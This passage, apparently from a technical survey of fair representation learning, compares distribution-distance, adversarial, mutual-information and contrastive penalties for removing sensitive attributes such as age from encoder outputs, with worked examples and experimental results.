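The Jeffrey divergence builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the two groups' probabilities for vectors drawn from one of them. Its standard Gaussian form is:

KL(P0 ‖ P1) = Σ [log(τ1/τ0) + (τ0² + δ²)/(2τ1²) − ½]

The version that Colombo and colleagues print lacks the factor of one half and swaps the two distributions. Their appendix also gives this one-sided expression as the Jeffrey divergence, which by their own definition is the average of both directions. In that average the logarithms cancel:

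J = ½ · [KL(P0 ‖ P1) + KL(P1 ‖ P0)] = ¼ · Σ [(τ0² + δ²)/τ1² + (τ1² + δ²)/τ0² − 2]

The Fisher-Rao distance is the length of the shortest path from one Gaussian to the other through the space of all such Gaussians, where a step counts as longer the easier it is to tell its two ends apart from data. For one coordinate it is:

d = √2 · log[(A + B)/(A − B)], with A = √(δ²/2 + (τ0 + τ1)²) and B = √(δ²/2 + (τ0 − τ1)²)

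The full distance is the square root of the sum of d² over the coordinates. Computing each of the three formulas takes time proportional to the number of vectors times the number of coordinates.

They are cheap because they discard everything except means and variances. The table applies each penalty to four pairs of groups that a simple rule can tell apart without error. (It divides by the group size when computing variances, and the MMD has σ = 1 and includes self-pairs.)

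| Younger writers | Older writers | MMD² | W | Gaussian W₂² | Jeffrey | Fisher-Rao |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 1.16 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3.24 |
| 0, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 8 | 3.24 |
| Half at −1, half at 1 | ¾ at 0, ⅛ at −2, ⅛ at 2 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), (−1, −1) | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 0.75 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so all three Gaussian penalties are zero, but the absolute value of Z is always 1 for younger writers and never 1 for older ones. In the fourth row, each coordinate on its own is −1 or 1 with equal frequency in both groups, but the product of the two coordinates always identifies the age group. A network trained to recover S could learn either rule, so a Gaussian penalty of zero doesn't show that Z is independent of S.

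How often trained encoders produce such patterns has to be measured. Colombo and colleagues checked the diagonal assumption on PAN16 and found that the covariance of the vectors became closer to diagonal as λ increased. This makes the fourth case less of a concern but doesn't address the third. They also tried a closed form of the MMD under the Gaussian assumption, which gave no protection against a classifier trained to recover S.

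### Lowering the penalty by shrinking Z

An encoder can bring the penalty close to zero without removing any information about age, by shrinking its outputs. In the second row of the table, dividing every value by ten cuts the squared MMD from 1.16 to 0.04, but a threshold at 0.15 still separates the groups perfectly. Dividing by ten again brings the squared MMD to about 0.0004. The main classifier can compensate fully by multiplying its weights by ten for each division, and AdamW's weight decay only mildly discourages this.

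Making the encoder outputs larger can also lower the penalty. With outputs {0, 10} and {20, 30}, the similarity between any two different vectors is practically zero, so the estimate without self-pairs is too.

HSIC with a Gaussian kernel of fixed width has the same two problems as MMD. When Z shrinks by some factor, the Wasserstein distance shrinks by the same factor, and its squared form shrinks by the square of that factor. The Jeffrey and Fisher-Rao penalties don't change, because they measure the gap between the groups relative to the spread within each group.

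The problem could arise in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), which trains a variational autoencoder with an MMD penalty of fixed kernel width, then stretches the encoder's outputs to fill the range from 0 to 1 before using them. The stretching would undo any shrinking that had lowered the penalty. The autoencoder has some protection against shrinking because it adds noise to each vector during training and its loss discourages very small noise. If the vectors shrank too far, the noise would make them hard to tell apart.

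Shrinking might also explain why, in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching* (2022), a heavier penalty sometimes left *more* information about S for an adversary to recover. The paper's explanation is a form of over-regularisation, but the cause is not established.

One remedy is to normalise Z before computing the penalty, by subtracting each coordinate's mean over the whole batch and dividing by its standard deviation. Dividing all values of Z by ten then doesn't change the penalty. Both groups have to be normalised together, since normalising them separately would erase the differences in mean and variance that the penalty is meant to measure.

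Another option is to let the kernel width follow the data. The median heuristic sets σ to the median distance between vectors. In the example, dividing the vectors by ten reduces σ from 1.5 to 0.15 and leaves the squared MMD at 0.92. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) found the origin of this rule unclear, though it is a common first choice where no principled method exists. If the program treats σ as a constant when it computes gradients, each step still pushes the encoder to shrink Z, even though recomputing σ on the next batch cancels the resulting drop in the penalty.

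An encoder can defeat an adaptive width too. If every vector in the example gets a second coordinate that is 0 or 100 equally often in both groups, the median distance rises to 100 and the squared MMD drops to about 0.0003, even though the first coordinate still separates the groups. Normalising each coordinate stops this trick but not every variant of it. If two coordinates contain the same noise and one also contains a trace of S, neither shows much dependence on S by itself, but subtracting one from the other reveals S.

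The number of coordinates also matters, because squared distances add up across them. For 300 standard normal coordinates, the average squared distance is 600, and a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives two points at that distance a similarity of e⁻³⁰⁰. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the squared distance by the number of coordinates, and also normalises HSIC itself. On CelebA, each of five kernel widths from 2 to 10 cut the demographic parity gap by at least 53% compared with ordinary training, and the best cut it by 65%. The kernel family mattered more than the width. A Laplacian kernel with the same penalty weight cut the gap by only 33%.

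### MMD-B-Fair: minimising the power of a test

Deka and Sutherland (2023), in *MMD-B-Fair*, penalise how reliably a statistical test could tell the groups apart instead of penalising the MMD itself. A two-sample test takes m vectors from each group, computes m times the squared MMD, and declares the groups different if the result exceeds a threshold c. The tester chooses c so that the test raises a false alarm with some small probability α, say 5%, when the distributions are identical. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. For large m it is approximately:

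power ≈ Φ((MMD² − c/m) / √V)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and V is the variance of the MMD estimate. Dividing by √V makes the penalty much less sensitive to the scale of Z, because shrinking Z lowers both the estimate and its standard deviation.

#### Why minimising is harder than maximising

Researchers first trained kernels to *maximise* power, to build better tests. They could drop the threshold and maximise MMD²/√V, since c/m becomes negligible when the sample is large and the groups clearly differ. Minimising power instead pushes the MMD close to zero, where the threshold largely determines the result. Without the threshold, the formula can't go below Φ(0) = 0.5, whereas a real test on identical groups gives a false positive only 5% of the time.

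The threshold c is hard to include because it changes every time the encoder does. When the groups are identical, m times the estimated MMD² follows an infinite mixture of chi-squared distributions, and c depends on the mixture's weights, which in turn depend on the data and the kernel. The standard way to estimate c is to shuffle the group labels many times, recompute the statistic each time, and take the value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. Deka and Sutherland tried this first, but it needed perhaps a hundred times as many matrix-vector multiplications as the MMD itself. Because the threshold and the MMD came from the same vectors, their errors were also strongly correlated, and training rarely pushed the power below about 0.5. Using separate vectors for the threshold helped but halved the effective batch size.

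#### How block tests help

A block test divides the vectors into b blocks of B, computes the squared MMD in each block, and averages the results. An average of many independent estimates is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of each one. The threshold therefore depends on a fixed number t, which is 1.645 for α = 5%, and the power becomes:

power ≈ Φ(√b · MMD² / √V_B − t)

V_B is the variance of the estimate from one block. If the MMD is zero, the power is Φ(−1.645) = 5%, as it should be. The power is 26% if the first term is 1 and 91% if it is 3. Only the ratio of the MMD to its standard deviation has to be estimated from the data.

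Deka and Sutherland never actually split the batch into blocks. They estimate MMD² from all the vectors in it, without self-pairs, and calculate the power that a block test of a chosen size would have. To estimate the variance, they pair each younger writer's vector aᵢ with an older writer's vector bᵢ and compute:

H_ij = k(a_i, a_j) + k(b_i, b_j) − k(a_i, b_j) − k(b_i, a_j)

Averaging H_ij over j gives h_i, the contribution of pair i. The estimated variance is 4/B times the variance of these contributions, plus a small constant divided by B. The constant keeps the denominator away from zero when the groups become alike, but it also means that shrinking Z enough would lower the estimated power. Since B enters as a simple factor, a batch of 32 can give a rough estimate for a much larger test.

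#### The full objective

If a kernel gives every pair the same similarity, the age test has no power, but the kernel is useless for the main task. The loss therefore subtracts the power of a second test, which tries to distinguish the two values of the main task label Y. In the running example, the encoder should separate tweets with mentions from those without, while making the two age groups hard to tell apart. Both tests use the same vectors and kernels, so the loss discourages shrinking Z to weaken the age test, because that would also weaken the test for Y.

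Power suits this subtraction better than the raw ratio MMD²/√V because it can't exceed 1. Once the test for Y succeeds almost every time, improving it further barely lowers the loss, so the encoder can only lower it much more by weakening the test for S. With raw ratios, the encoder could keep lowering the loss by making the mention classes more distinct while the age groups stayed just as easy to distinguish.

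One kernel is not enough, since the encoder could hide S at a scale to which that kernel is barely sensitive. Ideally, no kernel would distinguish the groups, but searching for the best kernel at every step would bring back the nested loop. Deka and Sutherland instead compute the power for a grid of Gaussian kernels with different widths and use the largest value for each of the two tests. This makes it harder to hide information by rescaling and adds no second network, but it doesn't cover differences between coordinates that only a more elaborate kernel would reveal.

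The method adds the usual classification loss and has two versions. The first aims at demographic parity by comparing the groups overall. This version struggles when Y and S are strongly correlated, because the encoder then has to both separate and merge nearly the same two sets of people. The second aims at equalised odds by comparing the groups within each value of Y and adding up the powers.

#### What the experiments found

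Deka and Sutherland trained both versions on three tabular datasets, with batches of 64 and ten random seeds. Their ablation on Adult supports using power as the penalty. When they penalised MMD²/√V directly and dropped the test for Y, the penalty overwhelmed the classifier, so the vectors were perfectly fair but main-task accuracy was no better than chance. When they penalised power instead, dropping the test for Y reduced fairness only slightly, and only at high accuracy.

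MMD-B-Fair also tests whether the vectors stay fair on new tasks. The encoders learned to predict a patient's mortality risk from medical insurance records, with age as the sensitive attribute, and ordinary classifiers were then trained on the vectors to predict five other conditions. The equalised-odds version gave accuracies of 67 to 73% and parity gaps of 4 to 18 percentage points. A rival method that estimates mutual information had gaps of at most 2.3 points but accuracies of only 54 to 69%. Another rival, which penalises a different distance between distributions, was slightly more accurate but had gaps of 15 to 46 points. MMD-B-Fair was a compromise between the two, and on average neither rival beat it on both measures.

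The evidence on how much information about the sensitive attribute remains is less consistent. On Adult, Deka and Sutherland found that a two-layer network could not predict gender from either version's vectors better than chance, at any penalty weight. A two-sample test with a *trained* kernel, using 64 vectors at a time, still detected a difference between the genders in the demographic-parity version at every weight. Shkabrii and colleagues later ran MMD-B-Fair on the same dataset, choosing settings that kept at least 95% of the ordinary model's average precision. Their two-layer network predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of 79.3%, compared with 79.1% from the ordinary model's vectors (chance is 50%). A difference in penalty weight alone doesn't explain the conflict, because Deka and Sutherland's result held at weak penalties too. The two studies also used different training schedules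 and ways of selecting models.

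## Penalties that need a second network

During training, a second network can learn to detect differences between the groups that a fixed formula misses. The penalty measures how well the network detects them. Below, ψ denotes the network's weights.

### Training against an adversary

An adversary h takes Z and outputs a probability for each value of S. Its objective is the opposite of the encoder's:

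adversary: minimise CE(h(Z), S) over ψ

encoder and classifier: minimise CE(C(Z), Y) − λ · CE(h(Z), S) over θ and φ

The penalty R is therefore the negative of the adversary's cross-entropy, as Colombo and colleagues write it. It is high when the adversary predicts age well.

A gradient-reversal layer trains all three networks in one backward pass. Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues introduced it to adapt a classifier from one kind of data to another. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary, leaving Z unchanged on the forward pass and multiplying the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. Training minimises the sum CE(C(Z), Y) + CE(h(Z), S). The adversary's weights get the ordinary gradient and improve, while the encoder gets ∂CE(C(Z), Y)/∂θ − λ · ∂CE(h(Z), S)/∂θ. Suppose that raising one coordinate of Z would increase the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.3. Without the layer, gradient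 descent would lower that coordinate and help the adversary. With λ = 2, the layer changes the gradient to −0.6, so the encoder raises the coordinate instead.

With one joint step per batch, the adversary can lag behind the encoder. The nested loop gives it time to catch up. Colombo and colleagues describe this loop in 2022, and Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Information-Theoretic Objective to Disentangle Representations for Fair Classification*, add the freezing steps:

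```
initialise encoder θ, classifier φ, adversary ψ
repeat until all three converge:
    freeze θ
    repeat U times:                            # nested loop
        sample a batch (x, s, y) from D'
        update φ on cross_entropy(C(f(x)), y)
        update ψ on cross_entropy(h(f(x)), s)
    unfreeze θ, freeze φ and ψ
    sample a batch (x, s, y) from D
    update θ on cross_entropy(C(f(x)), y)
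                - λ * cross_entropy(h(f(x)), s)
    unfreeze φ and ψ
return θ, φ
```

D and D′ are separate parts of the training data, presumably so that the encoder doesn't face an adversary that has memorised its batch. (Both papers' pseudocode updates ψ on the full loss. Read literally, that would train the adversary to fail, so the version above writes out the two cross-entropies.)

There is no agreed value for U, the number of adversary updates per encoder update. Madras and colleagues use one. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) re-ran two later adversarial methods in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, using one update for the first and ten for the second, as the second method's designers recommend.

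The encoder's objective is also flawed because cross-entropy has no upper limit. With two groups of equal size, an adversary that has no information about the group gives each a probability of 50% and has a loss of 0.69. If it gives the true group only 1%, its loss is 4.6, which is better still under the encoder's objective. But if the adversary is wrong about every tweet, Z still reveals age, because reversing the adversary's answers would make them all correct. A well-trained adversary would make that correction at once, so its loss would never stay above 0.69. If the adversary lags behind, the encoder can keep increasing the loss. MaxEnt-ARL, a method by Proteek Roy and Vishnu Boddeti, avoids this by training the encoder to maximise the entropy of the adversary's output, which is highest when the adversary gives every group the same probability.

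Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, blame the unbounded loss for the failures they saw at high λ. On DIAL, with race as the sensitive attribute, adversarial training broke down above λ = 5. In a text-generation task where S was one of five restaurant categories, it broke down at λ = 0.01 and above. Three compact pretrained encoders did worse in the 2023 experiments. Above λ = 0.1, their main-task accuracy fell to about 50%, and in some runs an attacker could still predict race with high accuracy.

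### Matching the adversary's loss to a fairness criterion

Madras and colleagues replace the cross-entropy with a score that corresponds directly to a parity gap. For demographic parity, the adversary maximises:

score = (share of group 0 it identifies correctly) + (share of group 1 it identifies correctly) − 1

An adversary that ignores Z scores 0, and one that is always right scores 1. Any classifier trained on Z can be turned into an adversary whose score equals the classifier's parity gap. The earlier classifier showed 52% of younger writers' tweets and 31% of older writers', a parity gap of 0.21. An adversary that guesses "younger" whenever this classifier shows a tweet, and "older" otherwise, is right about 52% of the younger writers and 69% of the older ones, so it scores 0.52 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.21. The best possible adversary does at least as well, so its score is an upper limit on the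 parity gap of every classifier that uses Z.

For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the label Y, and its score is the sum of the same calculation for Y = 0 and Y = 1. In the single-digit representation from the first section, Z was independent of age overall, so an adversary without the label scores 0. But among tweets with mentions, Z was 1 for 80% of the younger writers' tweets and 50% of the older writers'. Guessing "younger" when Z is 1 scores 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3. Among tweets without mentions, the opposite guess scores another 0.3. The total of 0.6 equals the gap in true positive rates plus the gap in false positive rates. For equal opportunity, the score includes the term for only one value of Y.

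Averaging within each group matters most when one group is small. Madras and colleagues give an example in which Z is one bit and 5% of people have S = 1:

| | S = 0 | S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 92% | 3% |
| Z = 1 | 3% | 2% |

An adversary trained with cross-entropy learns that the probability of S = 1 is 3% when Z = 0 and 40% when Z = 1. Both are below one half, so it always predicts S = 0 and its score is 0. Yet a classifier that copies Z accepts 3% of the majority and 40% of the minority, a gap of 37 percentage points that the group-averaged score detects.

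The example slightly overstates the problem, because the encoder trains on the adversary's probabilities rather than its guesses, and those probabilities change with Z. But using Z lowers the adversary's cross-entropy only from 0.199 to 0.167, so the encoder can gain at most 0.032 by removing a gap of 37 points. A suitable λ for a cross-entropy penalty therefore depends on how common the smaller group is.

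When the permitted gap on Adult was small, each of the three scores tended to give the best trade-off for its own criterion, and the parity score also did better than cross-entropy. At larger gaps the advantage was uneven, which Madras and colleagues attribute to the instability of adversarial training. They note that the group-averaged score can be hard to optimise by gradient descent and suggest that better options may exist.

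They then tested how much it helps to give the adversary the whole vector instead of only the classifier's output. They trained encoders on the Heritage Health dataset of patient records and insurance claims, with age (split at 70) as the sensitive attribute, and used the frozen vectors to predict ten medical conditions. They dropped the classification loss and trained the encoder to keep enough information to reconstruct its input. Otherwise, they explain, the adversary would remove everything irrelevant to the original label, including what the new tasks need.

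The adversary that received Z gave the smallest gaps in seven of the ten conditions. Its gaps in true and false positive rates summed to 0.16 on average, compared with 0.26 for ordinary classifiers trained directly on the records. When the adversary received only the classifier's output and the true label, the average was 0.25, so it gave almost no benefit on new tasks.

### Why a weak adversary is a weak penalty

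All of these guarantees assume the best possible adversary. To see what happens with a weaker one, compare its loss with the mutual information between Z and S:

I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

H(S) is the entropy of S, the lowest cross-entropy that a predictor can reach without Z. It is 0.69 nats (one bit) for two equal groups. H(S|Z) is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor could reach with Z. A real adversary can't do better than that, so CE(h(Z), S) ≥ H(S|Z), and therefore:

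I(Z;S) ≥ H(S) − CE(h(Z), S)

The right-hand side is the adversarial penalty plus the constant H(S), so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the mutual information. A low bound does not show that the mutual information is low, because the encoder may have either removed the information about age or stored it in a form that the adversary can't use. The mutual information exceeds the bound by the average KL divergence from the true probabilities of S given Z to the adversary's.

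An example from the previous section shows how large this difference can be. Younger writers had the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and older writers had (1, −1) and (−1, 1). An adversary that only computes a weighted sum of the coordinates can do no better than assign each age group a probability of 50% for every vector. Its cross-entropy is then 0.69, and the bound is 0. But the product of the coordinates always reveals the age group, so I(Z;S) is 0.69, the maximum. An adversary with a hidden layer could learn this rule, but the encoder might then encode age group with a more complicated one.

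Gupta and colleagues add that most methods don't find the best adversary of the chosen size, because they train the adversary for only one or a few gradient steps after each change to the encoder. Attackers do recover sensitive attributes from adversarially trained encoders (see the section on testing).

The value of a penalty that needs a second network is therefore a poor guide to leakage during training. In 2022, Colombo and colleagues compared each penalty with the accuracy of a newly trained attacker, using 50 checkpoints per penalty from runs on DIAL with different weights. Most of the fixed formulas had a correlation with attacker accuracy of at least 0.78. The exceptions, all on the mention task, were the Jeffrey divergence with both encoders and the Fisher-Rao distance with BERT. The adversary's loss and a trained estimate of mutual information both correlated poorly.

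### Estimating mutual information

Since the adversary gives only a lower bound, an obvious alternative is to estimate the mutual information itself. Its general definition is:

I(Z;S) = E[log (p(Z, S) / (p(Z) · p(S)))]

Here p(Z, S) is the joint density, and p(Z) · p(S) is what it would be if Z and S were independent. The measure is zero only when Z and S are independent, so it captures every kind of dependence. It also doesn't change when the encoder shrinks or stretches its outputs, a change that made several of the fixed formulas fail.

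These densities are unknown. If Z took only a few values, a program could count how often each occurred in each age group. But 64 tweets, each encoded as 300 real numbers, will almost certainly give 64 different vectors. Each vector would then occur in only one age group and would seem to identify it, so the estimate would be 0.69 whatever the encoder did. Researchers therefore train networks to approximate the densities or their ratio.

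**A lower bound: MINE.** Mohamed Belghazi and colleagues' method, proposed in 2018, trains a network T that scores pairs of a vector and an attribute value:

I(Z;S) ≥ E[T(Z, S)] − log E[exp T(Z, S′)]

S′ comes from a different, randomly chosen person. Training T to maximise the right-hand side tightens the bound, while the encoder minimises it. MINE therefore has the same weakness as an adversary, because a poor T gives a low bound. The exponential is also a problem because it can let a few high-scoring pairs dominate the average. When Colombo and colleagues combined MINE with their own penalties in 2022, training was highly unstable.

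**An upper bound: CLUB.** Pengyu Cheng and colleagues' estimator from 2020 compares the log-probability of each person's own attribute with that of a random person's:

CLUB = E[log p(S|Z)] − E[log p(S′|Z)]

With the true probabilities, this estimate is never below I(Z;S), so pushing it down would also push down the mutual information. In practice, a network q(S|Z) replaces p(S|Z), and the estimate can then fall below I(Z;S). In the example with the two coordinates, a network that can only use a weighted sum outputs 50% for everyone, so both terms are equal and the estimate is 0.

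Even with the true probabilities, CLUB can greatly overestimate mutual information. Suppose that the groups are equally large and Z identifies the right one with 99% probability. The mutual information is 0.64 nats, but CLUB is 2.25, because half the random pairs have a log-probability of −4.6. This may help to explain why Colombo and colleagues found only two kinds of result with CLUB in 2021. Either an attacker predicted race with about 60% accuracy and the main task was almost unaffected, or the attacker's accuracy was about 50% and few useful features were left.

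**An upper bound with a correction.** The 2021 paper's own estimator adds back what the adversary's bound leaves out:

I(Z;S) ≤ E[−log q̄(S)] + E[log q(S|Z)] + D

q̄(S) is the network's average output over all vectors, so the first term is at least H(S). The second term is minus the network's cross-entropy. D measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. If D is the KL divergence, it exactly cancels the network's error in the second term. The alternative is the Rényi divergence of order α:

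D_α = log E[r^(α−1)] / (α − 1), where r = p(S|Z)/q(S|Z)

For α above 1, the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence, so the upper bound on mutual information still holds. Colombo and colleagues tried α = 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8.

In the two-coordinate example, q is 50% everywhere and the true probability of each writer's group is 100%, so r is always 2. The three terms are 0.69, −0.69 and 0.69. They add up to 0.69, which is the correct answer, whereas the adversary and CLUB both gave 0.

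The ratio r is unknown in practice, so another network has to estimate it. This critic receives pairs of a vector and an attribute value, and learns to tell real pairs from pairs whose attribute value comes from q. If it gives a pair a probability c of being real, the estimate of r is c/(1 − c). In the example, an ideal critic would output 2/3 for every real pair, which gives the correct ratio of 2. But a critic that could only use a weighted sum of the coordinates would output 1/2, and the correction would be zero. The method therefore still depends on a network strong enough to find the remaining information. Colombo and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the estimates surrogates, since they may not be true upper bounds.

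On DIAL, both versions reduced the attacker's accuracy on race to chance and lowered main-task accuracy by about 5%. Protection changed more gradually with λ than it did under CLUB. Results were worse when Colombo and colleagues used the estimator as a baseline in 2022. With a recurrent encoder, the attacker still reached 55.7% on the mention task, and main-task accuracy was 7.5 points lower than without a penalty.

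The recent work described earlier does not provide a better estimate of dependence when the encoder outputs a vector of 300 numbers. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* still relies on an adversary, and the counting method of Monnier and colleagues works because predictions take few values.

### Penalising only what the label does not explain

When S and Y are correlated, penalising I(Z;S) conflicts with the main task, even if the estimate of I(Z;S) is perfect. If Z determines Y, then I(Z;S) can't be lower than I(Y;S). Colombo and colleagues (2023) therefore penalise I(Z;S|Y), the information that Z gives about S to someone who already knows the label. In the running example, Z may reveal that a tweet mentions someone, even if younger writers mention people more often, but it should reveal nothing else about age.

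This penalty therefore aims at equalised odds instead of demographic parity.

The method, called CLINIC, has no second network. It uses a contrastive loss, which compares each vector with others in the batch. For tweet i, the positives are tweets with the same label by writers from the other age group, and the negatives are tweets with the other label. Each tweet contributes:

C_i = average over positives p of log [exp(z_i · z_p / τ_p) / Σ over negatives n of exp(z_i · z_n / τ_n)]

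The penalty is minus the sum of these contributions. It pulls a younger writer's tweet with a mention towards older writers' tweets with mentions, and pushes it away from tweets without mentions. The temperatures τ_p and τ_n set how strongly the loss responds to similarity. A second version uses only negatives from the same age group as tweet i.

The objective is less closely tied to I(Z;S|Y) than its name suggests. The accompanying theorem shows that a low loss implies high mutual information between the paired vectors of the two groups, but it doesn't put an upper limit on I(Z;S|Y). The loss doesn't directly compare the two age groups' distributions within a label, so a small but consistent difference between them might barely increase the loss.

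Conditioning on the label helped in the experiments. With BERT on DIAL's mention task, the unpenalised encoder had a main-task accuracy of 82.7%, and an attacker predicted race with 79.1% accuracy. The first version of CLINIC lowered these figures to 81.6% and 52.0%. A contrastive penalty that ignored the label did worse on both measures, with a main-task accuracy of 76.6% and an attacker accuracy of 66.6%. On the sentiment task, CLINIC left more information about race, with an attacker accuracy of 58.3% and a main-task accuracy of 73.5%.

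CLINIC avoids the nested loop but needs large batches. On the sentiment task, small batches gave poor main-task accuracy, and good results required more than about 300 tweets per batch.

### A contrastive upper bound

Gupta and colleagues also use a contrastive loss, but they derive an upper bound on I(Z;S) itself. They start from an identity:

I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S)

The identity I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S) follows from the chain rule of mutual information. The encoder computes Z from X and independent noise, so S gives no further information about Z once X is known. The first term on the right is all the information Z gives about the input, and the second is the information it gives about the input when the sensitive attribute is already known.

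For example, suppose the only features of a tweet are whether it is conversational and whether it contains a slang word that all younger writers use and no older ones do. The features are independent, and each is present in half of all tweets. If Z records both, it gives two bits about the tweet, but only one bit to someone who already knows the writer's age. The difference, one bit, is the information Z contains about age. If Z records only whether the tweet is conversational, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

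#### Bounding the two terms

An upper bound on the difference requires an upper bound on the first term and a lower bound on the second.

For the first, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate, and Z is a random draw from that normal distribution. The average KL divergence from this distribution to a standard normal is at least I(Z;X):

I(Z;X) ≤ E[½ · Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − 2 log σ)]

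(The paper prints (σ + μ)² in place of μ² + σ².) The penalty is zero for a coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1, which is pure noise, and 3.8 nats for one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, which transmits a precise value.

For the second term, a network scores how well a vector z fits an input x. The loss compares the score of the true vector with the scores of all M vectors in the batch from the same group, including the true one:

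I(Z;X|S) ≥ E[log (e^score(z, x) / average over the M vectors z_j of e^score(z_j, x))]

All the candidates come from the same age group, so information about age doesn't help pick out the right one. The encoder can raise this term only by keeping other information about the tweet.

The scoring network is a second network, but it is not an adversary. A better score tightens the bound and also lowers the encoder's loss, so both networks train towards the same objective in a single loop. If the scoring network is weak, the penalty is too high rather than too low, which is the safer error. (Anyone implementing the method should follow the paper's equations, because the last line of its algorithm has the signs of both terms reversed.)

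The expression in this bound can't exceed log M, which is 3.5 nats for 32 tweets, because the true vector is among the M candidates. If Z carries more information than that about X, the excess adds to the penalty as if it were information about age. Gupta and colleagues found that they had to weight the two terms differently to get good trade-offs, and they doubled the second one in their main experiments. This may partly compensate for the limit, but with exact terms the doubled version equals I(Z;S) − I(Z;X|S), which is not an upper bound on I(Z;S). Their theorem that low mutual information limits the parity gap still holds, but this training loss doesn't show how low the mutual information is.

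Two earlier methods bound the same quantities differently. CVIB, by Daniel Moyer and colleagues, uses a decoder that reconstructs X from Z and S instead of the scoring network. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison on Adult, reconstruction gave high accuracy but large parity gaps, because a good reconstruction has to preserve most of the input. MIFR, by Jiaming Song and colleagues, combines an adversary with only the bound on I(Z;X). This bound is also an upper bound on I(Z;S), but a very loose one, because it penalises all information about the input.

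#### Why the classifier receives the sensitive attribute

The usual classification loss rewards high I(Y;Z). In Adult, where men have high incomes more often than women, an encoder can increase I(Y;Z) by storing gender, which the penalty is meant to prevent. Gupta and colleagues instead maximise I(Y;Z|S), the information Z adds about the label once S is known. They do this by giving S to the classifier as an extra input during training, so storing gender in Z brings no benefit. After training, they discard this classifier and train new ones on Z alone.

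Gupta and colleagues condition the reward on S and leave the penalty unconditional, so they still aim for demographic parity. CLINIC instead conditions the penalty on Y, which permits the dependence on S that the label explains.

On Adult, maximising I(Y;Z|S) reduced the parity gap sharply with only a slight loss of accuracy, while maximising I(Y;Z) lost more accuracy for the same reduction. The conditional objective can fail if Z is useful only in combination with S. Suppose that younger writers mention someone exactly when a tweet is conversational, and older writers exactly when it is not. Whether a tweet is conversational then predicts mentions perfectly for a classifier that also has the writer's age, but may be useless to one that doesn't. Gupta and colleagues describe this as an extreme case in which a fairness penalty is hardly needed, because the input is already independent of S.

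#### Trade-offs on Adult and Heritage Health

Gupta and colleagues trained each method at many settings, encoding each input as a vector of eight numbers. They then trained new classifiers on the frozen vectors and recorded the average accuracy and the largest parity gap over five runs. They summarised each trade-off curve by the area covering the combinations of accuracy and parity gap that the method could achieve, with accuracy measured above the majority baseline. They divided this area by that of an ideal classifier, which starts from the true labels and changes as few as possible to meet each limit on the gap, so the maximum score is 1.

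The comparison includes MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting, which trains an extra network to mask parts of the vector. The sensitive attribute in Heritage Health is age, split into nine groups, which the method of Madras and colleagues can't handle.

| Method | Adult, logistic regression | Adult, one hidden layer | Adult, random forest | Heritage Health, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
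| Gupta and colleagues | 0.309 | 0.307 | 0.303 | 0.319 |
| MIFR | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.231 | 0.202 |
| CVIB | 0.192 | 0.182 | 0.166 | 0.191 |
| Madras and colleagues | 0.235 | 0.155 | 0.089 | – |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.110 | 0 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.156 |

The contrastive method scored highest in every column. The comparison across classifiers also supports the argument about weak adversaries. Madras and colleagues' method scored 0.235 with logistic regression but 0.089 with a random forest, because the more flexible classifier made less fair predictions from the same vectors. The contrastive method's score barely changed between those two classifiers, although it dropped to 0.246 with a network with two hidden layers.

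The size of the lead is less certain. Trying more settings can only increase the area, and Gupta and colleagues tried about 30 settings for their own method but only 10 for that of Madras and colleagues. That can't explain the whole difference, since Adversarial Forgetting had 90 settings and scored lowest on Adult. Gupta and colleagues also rescaled every coordinate before training the classifiers, which is common but exposed information that some of the adversarial methods had only obscured.

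Exploring different penalty weights also takes less training with the contrastive method. Training 30 encoders from scratch took 6,000 epochs. Gupta and colleagues got an equally good curve by training one encoder for 200 epochs, then changing the weight in small steps and training for 20 more epochs after each step, which took 780 epochs in total.

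## Continuous attributes, several groups and missing attribute labels

The running example splits writers into two age groups at 35 because most penalties compare two sets of vectors. This split hides any difference within each group. Suppose Z is a single digit, 1 for writers aged 18 to 25 or 35 to 49 and 0 for everyone else. If the share of writers with a 1 is the same in both groups, every penalty that compares the groups is zero, but Z still separates 20-year-olds from 30-year-olds without error.

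Narrower bins leave too few people in each. Five-year bins from 18 to 77 make 12 groups, and a batch of 64 tweets has about five from each group if the groups are equally common. With one-year bins, the batch has about one from each. Distances computed from such small samples are very noisy and too high on average.

### Smoothing over age

Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, do without bins by comparing the writers of each age with all writers. Their penalty is the average of these comparisons:

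R = E over S of D(Z given S, Z)

D is a distance between two distributions, here the MMD. Kong and colleagues chose the MMD because it has a closed form, whereas the Wasserstein distance would need a separate optimisation for every person in the batch.

The difficulty is estimating the distribution of Z at one exact value of S, since the data may contain only one person with that value. Kernel smoothing borrows from people with similar values. For writer i, every other writer j gets a weight that falls with the difference in age:

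w_ij = K(S_i, S_j) / Σ over k ≠ i of K(S_i, S_k), with K(s, s′) = exp(−(s − s′)² / 2γ²)

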